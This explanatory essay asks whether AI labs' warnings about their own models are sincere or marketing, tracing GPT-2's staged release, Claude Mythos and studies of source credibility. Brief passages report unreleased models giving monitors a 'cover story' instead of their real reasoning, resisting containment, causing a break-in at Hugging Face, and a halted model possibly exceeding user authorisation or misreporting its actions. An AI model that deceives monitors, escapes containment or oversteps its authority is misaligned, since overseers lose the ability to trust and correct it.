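# When AI safety warnings look like marketing, and what false alarms cost in credibility

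## Why is a company's warning about its own product hard to read?

An AI company that announces "this model is too dangerous to release" is claiming both that people would be harmed if the public could use the model and that the model can do things earlier models could not, well enough to matter. Anyone who believes the first claim has usually accepted the second, which the company would also like its customers and investors to believe. The announcement can therefore be a precaution, promotion or both, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

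OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 over safety concerns in 2019, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a repeat of that move. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic described Mythos as so skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that it was too dangerous to release. The danger Anthropic described came from this skill, so warning about the model also meant saying it was highly capable.

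Some warnings flatter the product less. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model that had not met its safety threshold. The worry was that the model might exceed what a user had authorised or misreport what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli made an unflattering comparison to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A reader may still suspect some boasting, since a model has to be fairly capable before its overstepping can hurt anyone.

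### What outsiders can check

An AI lab is an organisation, usually a company, that researches and builds AI models. A model is a program produced by training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program gives useful output. A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, either by publishing the numbers, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model, or by selling access while the model stays on the lab's own computers. A lab that withholds a model does neither. A lab can also limit a release. In a restricted release, it gives the model only to chosen users because of the model's risks, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In a staged release, it publishes smaller versions before larger ones and watches for misuse.

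A company can keep using a model that it withholds from the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that staff are arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So when a company calls a model too dangerous to release, readers still don't know whether it is safe inside the company.

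Outsiders can't test claims about a withheld model by using it, so they must rely on the lab's own documents and the word of people who work there. Labs publish system cards, which Quanta Magazine (2026) likens to product labels that describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Companies publish these cards voluntarily and choose what goes in them, although the cards look like compulsory disclosures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 recounts an episode that others have since retold as a scary story about AI, but it leaves out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Anyone can confirm that omission by reading the card. Quanta Magazine also suggests that a frightening card may be "the best advertising money can't buy", but this is a guess about motive.

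The law does little to fill the gap. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found that companies were largely free to decide whether to release a model, and that the European Union had the most comprehensive rules. When OpenAI halted its roll-out in September, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the news but asked for a way to find out how the company had reached its decision and for independent oversight of such choices. Baronchelli also thought OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

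Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a withheld model is powerful, but they usually have to take it on trust that the model is dangerous. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without access to the model. Mills's sources also said that the strongest models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some gave human monitors a "cover story" in place of their real reasoning. These sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception because it happened on somebody else's computers.

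### Criti-hype

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Most hype promises something good, but Lee Vinsel, whom Vice introduces as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, pointed out that alarm can also exaggerate what a technology can do. In the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel used the name "criti-hype" for critical writing that inflates hype and, in words quoted by Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, "feeds and nourishes on the hype". Such a critic accepts the vendor's claims about what the technology can do and disagrees only about whether that is good.

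In a speech at Stanford University, Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiratorial thinking. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* objected that accusing technology firms of brainwashing the public with machine learning helps those firms. A firm that sells advertising would be glad for advertisers to believe the accusation. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, found a similar problem in debates over software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. A legislator who discusses only whether the software is biased has already accepted that it detects emotions, though Sharma classes it among systems that can never do what their makers claim.

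Vinsel had people outside the companies in mind. According to Umbau, one of Vinsel's examples was Shoshana Zuboff, who writes on surveillance capitalism and, in Umbau's view, often repeats marketing claims uncritically. Later writers have applied the term to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". That definition includes a motive, which Vinsel's does not require, since Zuboff had nothing to sell. The more useful definition leaves out the motive and covers criticism or alarm, from anyone, that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, works with a similar idea and counts talk of apocalypse among the building blocks of the hype.

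A warning that repeats a company's claims about its model is criti-hype only if those claims are inflated, however well the warning suits the company. Umbau applied the term to the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models, and dismissed the letter's central claim as nonsense because ChatGPT was only "a text generator". Three years later, a model of broadly the same family has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics need to check the charge of inflation afresh for each model, because it depends on what the model can do. Umbau's other complaint, that the letter drew attention away from exploited labour and surveillance, does not depend on how capable the models are.

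### Sincerity, truth and profit

An interested source is a person or company that gains or loses money, power or standing if its warning is believed. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the usual question of what such sources have to gain. The question applies equally to people who reassure. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) notes that Yann LeCun, the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. The question also applies to critics. Jones's essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that asks for donations on the same page.

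People often confuse three questions about a warning: whether the warner believes it, whether it is true, and whether the warner profits from it. Saying that the warner has a stake answers only the third. The answers can vary independently, as some made-up cases from the roofing trade show.

| Sincere? | True? | Profitable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A roofer finds rot, tells the owner that the roof will not last the winter, is right, and gets the job. |
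| Yes | No | Yes | A roofer mistakes an old stain for a leak and replaces a sound roof. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A roofer tells the whole street the same story without climbing a ladder, and one of the roofs happens to be rotten. |
| No | No | Yes | The same roofer sells a new roof to the neighbour, whose old one was fine. |
| Yes | Yes | No | An employee tells customers that the firm used bad tiles, and the firm dismisses the employee. |
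| Yes | No | No | An employee resigns over tiles that turn out to be good. |

Insincere warnings that bring the warner nothing are possible too, but it is hard to see why anyone would bother with them.

Roofers, doctors and mechanics routinely give warnings that are sincere, true and profitable. Arguments about AI tend to overlook this. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes a former technology executive who calls the warnings partly fundraising, and presents as the opposing view that they "could also simply be honest", though they could be both. New Lines Magazine recognised that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried stood to gain publicity from talk of an AI apocalypse and might also believe it.

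Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, separates the sincerity of a warning from its commercial value more carefully than most. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had written that colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the danger can be real, and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering. A buyer may reason that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation can also answer emails. Serazio calls such talk part of the sale "intentional or not", without disputing that it is sincere.

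Alexander argues instead that the warnings are not a plot to raise share prices, and offers three kinds of evidence that address different questions.

- Experts outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This bears on truth, as far as expert opinion can.
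- Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology at all. This bears on sincerity, and a belief can be old and mistaken.
- As a scheme to make money, Alexander thinks, the warnings would be "incredibly dumb". This bears on profit.

Alexander concludes that the cynical stories are "clearly false". The evidence counts against a deliberate plot, but it does not weaken Serazio's point, because a warning can help sell a product even if nobody planned it that way.

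### Hits, false alarms and misses

People usually learn whether a warning was true only later, if at all. Researchers who study warnings sort the outcomes by whether someone gave a warning and whether the event then happened.

| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Nobody warned** | Miss | All clear |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur. The term does not imply carelessness or dishonesty, because a careful and honest forecaster will produce some false alarms, and a liar can score a hit by luck. The table also does not cover the company's claim about its model's power. A company can be right about how capable its model is and still raise a false alarm about the damage it will do.

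Many of the warnings of 2026 cannot yet be placed in any of the four boxes. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance over roughly ten years. That forecast will be hard to score even after ten years, because it already implies that most likely nothing will happen. Jones includes such warnings in a long list of technology predictions, alongside Bill Gates's 2004 promise to eliminate spam within two years, and remarks that none of the alarms has come to pass. Gates's promise missed its deadline, but the extinction forecasts have not reached theirs. Withholding a model also changes what happens next, so if no harm follows, the warning may have been wrong or the precaution may have worked.

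### The message and the messenger

Credibility is the extent to which an audience treats a source's statement as evidence that it is true. It depends on whether the audience thinks the source is competent enough to know the truth and honest enough to tell it. An AI lab's credibility is hard to judge because developing a model gives the lab both knowledge of the model and a stake in what people believe about it. Nearly everyone who has seen a withheld model at work is paid by the company that owns it.

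To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a withheld model is dangerous, and that the company would announce a danger in 90% of the cases where one existed. If the reader thinks the company would also make the announcement in 90% of harmless cases, because it helps sales, the estimate stays at 20%. If the company would do so in only 30% of harmless cases, the estimate rises to about 43%. The announcement doesn't lower the estimate in either case, so even a reader who thinks the company would make it regardless shouldn't take it as evidence that the model is safe.

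Readers can accept a message without trusting the messenger. A reader who thinks Anthropic is thoroughly dishonest can still accept the Riemann proof, because the proof does not rest on Anthropic's word. But a warning can sound like marketing even when it comes from someone other than the company. OpenAI reportedly planned, at the US government's request, to give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of business customers. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raised the concern that this, too, was great marketing, because it suggested that the product was so powerful that the government did not think anyone should have it.

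Repeated alarms may also reduce trust, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Jones describes experiencing something similar, admitting to having "no idea" whether a new catastrophe is real or a share offering is on the way. Jones no longer trusts the people giving the warnings but still believes much of what they say, and in the same essay describes rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk. Jones criticizes Coxon for giving no evidence but gives none for this risk either.

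## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could write a page or more of coherent prose on a subject the user chose. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fictional biologist named Jorge Pérez and an expedition. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable.

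OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for producing text and a much smaller version of the model. It kept back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, meaning the values of its parameters. The reason it gave was concern that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four misuses it could imagine:

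- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing

OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 "an experiment" and added "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It pointed out that biologists and computer security researchers had long debated what to publish, and it expected AI researchers to need similar norms. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but thought that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise to release the larger versions. The section on release strategy ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

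### From "an experiment" to "too dangerous"

The word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, but it was in headlines within a day. Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", one of several headlines that Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* called fear-mongering. In the Independent, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the phrase to OpenAI, but the OpenAI sentence quoted further down expressed concern about "large language models" in general. TechCrunch's headline, which Bailey reposted, described the model as "considered too dangerous to release" without identifying who considered it so. The attribution to OpenAI was still in use in November, when OpenAI published the full model and The Verge's headline, as reposted on Slashdot, was *OpenAI Has Published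 the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*.

The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* traced much of the confusion to an email that OpenAI sent to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. Half of the email described GPT-2 and half discussed whether releasing such models was ethical, so journalists easily conflated the two. OpenAI later said that it was unsure whether GPT-2 was safe and worried more about text generators in general, but had not meant to imply that it knew this model was dangerous. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not".

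The headlines had some basis in OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI had also written that it was not releasing the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Its vice president of engineering, David Luan, told Wired that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate "high quality fake news". Futurism's *Amazing new AI churns out coherent paragraphs of text* repeated the remark. "Too dangerous to release" is a fairly good summary of what OpenAI did, but it leaves out how unsure OpenAI was and turns a worry about a kind of technology into a finding about one model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called such a headline "overwrought" while describing GPT-2's text as "astoundingly humanlike".

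### The argument among researchers

According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019), some AI researchers saw the decision to hold back GPT-2 as a "smart precaution" and others as a "publicity stunt". Academic researchers mostly disliked it. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarized their objections in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the lab of using danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

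Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, made the fullest case against OpenAI in the essay *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, which Zeus News reproduced. Lipton thought the work was good but ordinary, and that "any of tens of equally strong NLP labs" (NLP is natural language processing) could be expected to produce a similar advance within a month or two. If so, withholding one lab's copy would achieve nothing. Lipton also thought that OpenAI had probably orchestrated the media coverage, and that it had a history of using its blog to publicize immature work. Yet Lipton found it plausible that the model's fake articles had genuinely alarmed the staff, and allowed that both sides might be partly right.

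Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had received early access to the results while no researcher Gardner knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," Gardner added. Wired had tried the model, which responded to the prompt "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" with political conspiracy theories. The complaint is strong because the people best able to judge whether GPT-2 was new or dangerous had to rely on selected samples. But it does not prove that OpenAI wanted publicity for its own sake. A lab that hoped to start a public debate about publishing would also brief the press, though it would have had good reason to brief researchers too.

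Howard defended OpenAI, likening the problem to zero-day threats, which are security flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an essay on each side. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the point that Photoshop had not ruined public life. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* agreed that misuse was a real concern, but argued that suppressing access is appropriate for only some dangerous technologies, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research.

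The two sides agreed more about the danger than the jokes suggested. Lipton had considered fake text a risk since 2015, after training a model that could imitate the style of individual product reviewers. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether one lab could reduce the risk by withholding one model.

Experts had trouble seeing GPT-2 as an outsider would. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems recalled searching through a model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's unicorn story. A communication researcher at Northwestern University similarly told Lipton that specialists might have lost sight of how remarkable the results were.

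### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-2 and said that it would share the largest versions with selected partners in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the episode, describes the whole period from February as a staged release. But the February announcement contained no such plan, and The Decoder treats the May announcement as a change of position.

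| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the *Release Strategies* report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

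(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before releasing each larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from it, what misuse the company had observed, and how soon others might publish something similar. Four universities and institutes received the larger models for research, some under a legal agreement that Solaiman and colleagues say took extensive negotiation. This partly addressed Gardner's complaint, but only for the institutions OpenAI chose.

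By November other organisations had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay was mostly a demonstration of how a lab might handle a more dangerous model.

### The copies

OpenAI had predicted that others would reproduce GPT-2, and they did so within months. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Leahy explained in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that the copy was weaker than the original but that releasing it would still undermine the message about caution. Students at Brown University built and published their own copy, partly to show that this was possible.

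The copies badly weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" could no longer work once OpenAI had described the method and published a small version, because anyone motivated enough could build the model. In a 2019 comment quoted by The Decoder, the engineer Chip Huyen similarly said that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

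Some developers took up the idea. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in steps GROVER, a model that generates and detects fake news, and Hugging Face held back some of its language models. The GROVER team also argued against secrecy. Their generator was good at recognising machine-written text, including its own, so they thought releasing such models could help defenders. Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this argument but replied that release also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect.

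A staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

### What OpenAI found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, tested whether people found news stories written by GPT-2 credible. They had each size of the model continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraph or two, then picked the three or four most readable of 20 attempts. People found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article.

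Hand-picking flatters a model, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script filtered the stories automatically. They scored credibility out of ten, combining clarity, accuracy and believability:

| Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Many participants noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI cited the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. The scores support the narrow claim that the full model added little to what anyone could already download. They do not show that the text was harmless, since people found all three versions fairly convincing.

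OpenAI had trouble reliably detecting text written by GPT-2. In May its simple detector, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. By November a better detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI said was still too low to rely on alone. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, and a detector were right about 95% of each kind, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be by people.

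The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could then write consistent propaganda for each ideology. To see whether anyone was actually misusing the model, OpenAI watched public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be writing code to do it.

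Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to the media attention that followed the announcement, and found that it had declined by mid-May. If they were right, the warning or its coverage led some people to consider misuse. They also acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. Because the largest model was not public while they watched, the lack of misuse is better evidence about the smaller versions than about the one that caused the alarm.

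### Clark's retrospective

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, did much of the public defending of the announcement. He later co-founded Anthropic, and in June 2024 he looked back on GPT-2 in the newsletter Import AI. Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened by then, but mostly with much better models released far later. He also judged the effects less serious than OpenAI had expected, writing that "the internet still has integrity". In his view, the most disruptive use so far was the mass production of low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

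Clark thought the team had worried about the wrong people. The team had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few groups had comparable skills and money. Misuse spread only after products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. Clark also regretted having so little evidence for the list. OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had warned of impersonation without running an experiment on it.

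Clark also suspected that holding GPT-2 back had increased the number of copies, because it gave people a "desire to 'prove us wrong'". The evidence for such a backlash is mixed. The Brown students fit this description, but Leahy changed course after hearing the case for caution, and the GROVER team released its model in steps. Clark's argument about cost is more solid, because no lab can keep a technology scarce for long when its price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, and Clark reckoned that training the same model would cost about $250 five years later. Willison (2024), commenting on the essay, put the later figure at around $20.

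Clark still fully endorsed the 2019 announcement's call for governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its capabilities. Clark had become more cautious about other policies, and worried about proposals to license AI developers or pause development. By then Clark was an executive at an AI company and had a stake in how AI was regulated. The admissions about GPT-2 are easier to believe, since they hardly flatter Clark or the others who made the decision.

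### Which claims held up?

| Claim | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 could write text that people believe (OpenAI) | Right, as the Cornell studies showed within the year. |
| People would use language models for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam (OpenAI) | Right about the misuses, but years early. They came mostly with better and easier models. |
| GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release (the headlines) | Wrong, as far as anyone has shown. OpenAI had raised the possibility without asserting it. |
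| Holding back would buy time (OpenAI) | Right for a few months. Students published a copy before the nine months were up. |
| The work was ordinary, and others would soon match it (Lipton) | Right about the method, and only somewhat early on the timing. |
| The model was nothing special (academic critics) | Wrong about where it led. Much larger models built on the same principle now have more than a billion users. |
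| The announcement was a publicity stunt (several critics) | Unproven. OpenAI courted the press, but nobody has produced evidence that it did not believe its own concerns. |

The last charge applies less well to GPT-2 than to later models, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2. Press reports in February described OpenAI as a nonprofit, although MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit by August. OpenAI could still gain recruits and standing from the attention. Clark recalled that people saw the announcement as "weird marketing for a trinket" and that the strategy was extremely unpopular, so OpenAI also lost goodwill among researchers.

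### GPT-2 in the arguments of 2026

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, commentators immediately compared the decision to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, wrote that the industry had "come full circle". Two months later Anthropic released the model publicly with added safeguards, and Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this a routine of "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Clark and the Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had all signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of running "literally the same play for seven years".

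The names are on the announcement, so it is reasonable to ask whether these people habitually raise alarms. But the sequence Marcus describes doesn't show why they held GPT-2 back, because a staged release is supposed to end in release whether the lab is cautious or only wants attention. Marcus also calls the 2019 post the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", and The Decoder puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration. OpenAI's actual warning was less confident than that, but its successors are judged by the stronger version.

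The Decoder nonetheless thought the comparison favoured Anthropic, because in 2019 OpenAI had mostly described harms it could imagine, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws Mythos had found in widely used software. It quoted the developer Simon Willison, who granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but added, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted."

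## How do audiences judge whether a warner is sincere?

Willison could judge Anthropic's warning about Mythos by the software flaws the model had found. Most people who heard the warning could not assess that evidence, so they had to judge Anthropic instead. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people judge sources, mostly by showing them short articles or advertisements. The experiments suggest that people rely on their existing opinion of a source and what they think it stands to gain. The experiments do not measure whether the source deserves to be believed.

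### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a history course at Yale a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Each article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted name in others. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students answered an opinion questionnaire five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who were present all three times.

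To measure persuasion, Hovland and Weiss counted the opinions that moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted those that moved away. Straight after reading, the net shift was 23.0% for articles under trusted names and 6.6% for the same articles under distrusted names. For the submarine article, it was 36% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under Pravda's. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, and Hovland and Weiss summed up the attitude to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". A trusted name did not always help, since a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine on the future of cinemas.

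Four weeks later the gap had closed. The net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this kind of delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought people remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source, although more than half could still name the source when asked.

The sleeper effect, in which a distrusted source's message becomes more persuasive over time, has proved hard to reproduce. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reports seven replications with 656 people in total, none of which found it. Trusted sources did lose some of their influence over time, at least when people were not prepared to argue back. Later researchers obtained the sleeper effect under narrower conditions, chiefly when people learned who the source was only after reading a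 persuasive message. So a trusted source's advantage probably fades, but a distrusted source cannot count on becoming more persuasive.

Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a source and its position are so closely linked that people think of them together. A claim such as "Mythos is too dangerous to release" is hard to remember without remembering Anthropic. People could more easily forget the source of a general claim, such as that AI can find flaws in almost any software.

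### Arguing against one's own interest

A source with a terrible reputation can persuade people by arguing against its own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read the views of either a criminal or a respected public official on how powerful the courts should be. The students were unmoved when the criminal argued for weaker courts, but they found the criminal's argument for stronger courts about as persuasive as the official's. Presumably they thought a criminal would not ask for stronger courts without meaning it.

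In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978), students read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment, after learning something that led them to expect either that position or the opposite one. The speech persuaded them more when it contradicted their expectation, because they then thought the facts had compelled the candidate to take that position.

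Eagly and colleagues distinguished two reasons why an audience might discount a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a one-sided picture of the facts because of their background. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the facts but has a reason not to report them accurately, such as wanting to please the audience. Critics who call AI warnings marketing usually have a reporting bias in mind. But a lab may also attract people who already believe that AI will be extremely powerful, and their warnings could be sincere but one-sided.

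Organisations can surprise people in a similar way. Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, analysed survey data on public trust in industry, government and citizens' groups as sources of information about environmental risks. People tended to trust organisations more when they saw them as knowledgeable, honest and caring. Trust rose most when an organisation defied the negative stereotype of its kind. For industry, which people suspected of not caring about the public, this meant showing concern. Because a survey is weaker evidence than an experiment and shows only which perceptions go together, it does not establish that a company can earn trust simply by sounding concerned.

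### Recognising a sales pitch

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn about persuasion tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Once people recognise something as a selling tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, a shop assistant's compliment on a coat sounds friendly, but a customer who suspects that the assistant compliments everyone who tries one on will treat it as evidence about the assistant more than about the coat.

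According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether people look for a motive depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A headline about a dangerous model easily brings a selling motive to mind in the week of a share offering, but might not have done so a year earlier.

Two reviews of many studies broadly support the model. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) found that people who recognised a persuasion attempt usually resisted it more and thought less of what the marketer had done, though results varied considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, combined 61 papers on disclosures that a company had paid for what people were reading or watching. The disclosures made people like the brand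 less.

Commentators have described a tactic that readers can now look for in AI warnings. Someone who has read Marcus's "Scare, hype, release" may see the next restricted release as the same tactic again, even if the new model is much more dangerous than the last. Persuasion knowledge, meaning people's beliefs about what marketers are trying to do, protects them from manipulation when those beliefs are right but leads them to dismiss an honest warning when the beliefs are wrong.

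### Warnings that made products more attractive

The charge that danger sells AI assumes that a warning can make people want a product, as warnings have in a few experiments. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people in Israel advertisements with or without a warning about side effects. In one study, 71 smokers could order a new brand of cigarettes for delivery either within a day or in three months. In two others, 74 women could buy an artificial sweetener and 76 men rated a hair-loss medicine, either immediately after seeing the advertisement or two weeks later.

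| Product and timing | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivered within a day | 0.75 packs | 3.00 packs |
| Cigarettes, delivered in three months | 5.16 packs | 0.87 packs |
| Sweetener, bought immediately | 0.33 packages | 5.50 packages |
| Sweetener, bought two weeks later | 2.92 packages | 0.80 packages |
| Hair-loss medicine, rated immediately | 3.17 out of 7 | 4.29 out of 7 |
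| Hair-loss medicine, rated two weeks later | 4.94 out of 7 | 3.35 out of 7 |

The warnings put people off when there was no delay, but after a delay, people who had seen a warning wanted the product more than those who had not. Steinhart and colleagues explained this with construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. The details of the side effects fade, but people still remember the advertisement as honest about the product's drawbacks. In the hair-loss study, the warning did not at first affect how trustworthy people found the advertisement. Two weeks later, they rated its trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7 with the warning and 3.35 without it.

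These results need more support. The studies in the table averaged fewer than 20 people per group, and orders varied so much that a few smokers placing large orders could have changed the average a lot. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested the underlying theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They found that distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with a large effect of 0.92 in the original experiment.

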